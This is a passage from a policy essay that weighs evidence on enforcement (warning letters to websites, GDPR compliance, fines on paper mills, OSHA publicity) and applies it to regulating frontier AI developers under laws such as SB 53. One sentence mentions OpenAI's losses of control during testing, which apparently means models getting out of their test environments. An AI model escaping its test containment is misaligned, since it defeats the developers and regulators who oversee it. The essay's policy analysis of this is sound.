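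The strongest experiment on privacy enforcement involved no fines. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) found 4,754 German websites that used Google's visitor-counting software without a legally required privacy setting. They wrote to most of the owners and left a random group alone. Of the owners they contacted, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the others. Letters from a university law group worked best, with 76.3% of recipients fixing the problem, compared with 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that mentioned only privacy.

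Warnings worked on the website owners but had no detectable effect on the paper mills. The website owners had often made an honest mistake that was easy to correct, and nearly a fifth of those who answered a survey had not known that their site used the software. A paper mill that files monthly discharge reports already knows when it has broken its limit. Warnings therefore seem to correct breaches made in ignorance, as Ayres and Braithwaite expected of the bottom of their pyramid, but to do little about deliberate ones.

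Compliance also depends on how easily a duty can be checked. The GDPR requires companies to disclose certain facts in their privacy policies, which is easy to check, and to write the policies clearly, which is harder to check. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance With Limited Enforceability*, found that German firms disclosed more after the law took effect but did not write more readably. Firms did better on readability where the local regulator had a larger budget, but the budget made no difference to disclosure. Similarly, AI developers will probably publish the safety frameworks the law requires regardless of the regulator's funding, but only a well-funded regulator is likely to get them to include specific commitments.

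### From paper mills to AI developers

Applying these findings to frontier AI is a matter of judgement. The table lists four ways AI developers differ from the firms in these studies and how those differences are likely to affect each finding.

| Finding elsewhere | Few developers | Rare harms | Frequent releases | Global firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections reduce harm at the inspected firm | Strengthens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
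| A fine deters other firms | Mixed | Weakens | Weakens | Mixed |
| Publicity deters other firms | Mixed | Weakens | Little effect | Strengthens |
| Targeted inspections beat random ones | Weakens | Weakens | Strengthens | Little effect |
| Escalation beats flat penalties | Strengthens | Weakens | Mixed | Weakens |

An authority overseeing about eight developers could inspect each one every year and remember its record, so it would rarely have to choose which to inspect. All of them would hear about a fine within hours. But a press release about one developer could influence only about seven others, whereas OSHA's press releases reached large numbers of employers. The leading AI companies are already in the news every day, so an official notice may add little. Companies in a small group can also more easily dismiss a rival's punishment as a special case, as OpenAI's competitors may do with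 California's lawsuit.

All of these findings are weaker because harm is rare. A paper mill has a numerical pollution limit, so when the authority fines the mill upriver, everyone knows exactly what to avoid. A developer that reads about a rival's fine for inadequate testing can't be sure whether its own testing would have passed. Inspectors can see an unguarded saw, but they can't tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon unless someone runs a good test. Gujarat's regulator had poor information, but it still targeted its visits far better than chance because it had some idea which plants were polluting. To choose whom to inspect, an AI regulator would have to rely on tips, incident reports and gaps in published documents.

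Publicity is less effective against AI companies for a related reason. The employers in Johnson's study feared the reactions of the workers whose safety was at stake, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model mostly don't work for the company that built it. AI companies do depend on scarce engineers who could leave, some of whom care a great deal about safety, but it is unclear whether a press release would influence them.

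Escalating sanctions can prevent a serious offence only if smaller ones come first, and a catastrophic release might come without any. But OpenAI's losses of control during testing are such a series of smaller offences, and late reports or repeated security lapses would be too. A regulator could inspect the company more closely until it had rebuilt its test environments, much as the Environmental Protection Agency did with the Texas refinery.

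The effects of enforcement wear off sooner when companies release new models often. The refinery's new equipment kept working after the inspectors had gone, but a developer has to repeat its safety tests for each new model. Inspections should therefore have longer-lasting effects on things that carry over between models, such as security and the isolation of test systems. The mills' caution had faded considerably by the second year after a fine, and an AI case can take that long to finish. But companies with frequent releases also build up a record quickly, which helps escalation. Targeting becomes more valuable too, because a small office can't evaluate every release.

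Borders limit some enforcement tools more than others. OSHA's inspectors could drive to the workplaces they supervised, but the AI Office has no power to enter premises outside the EU. Unless authorities share their records, California could treat a company as a first offender even if the EU considers it a repeat offender. News of a violation crosses borders easily, however, and corrections sometimes spread too. Google's European banner and Waymo's pause outside California both suggest that a global company will extend a local correction when running two versions isn't worth the trouble.

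Fines averaging $48,000 greatly improved the mills' compliance, and larger fines added little. But mills could often stay within their limits through better maintenance or a small change in production, so a slightly higher chance of a modest fine was enough to persuade them to comply. Modest fines may also persuade an AI developer to file reports on time or keep careful test logs, but they are unlikely to deter one that would lose a $50 million head start by complying. The mill results are therefore weak evidence that SB 53's $1 million cap is adequate.
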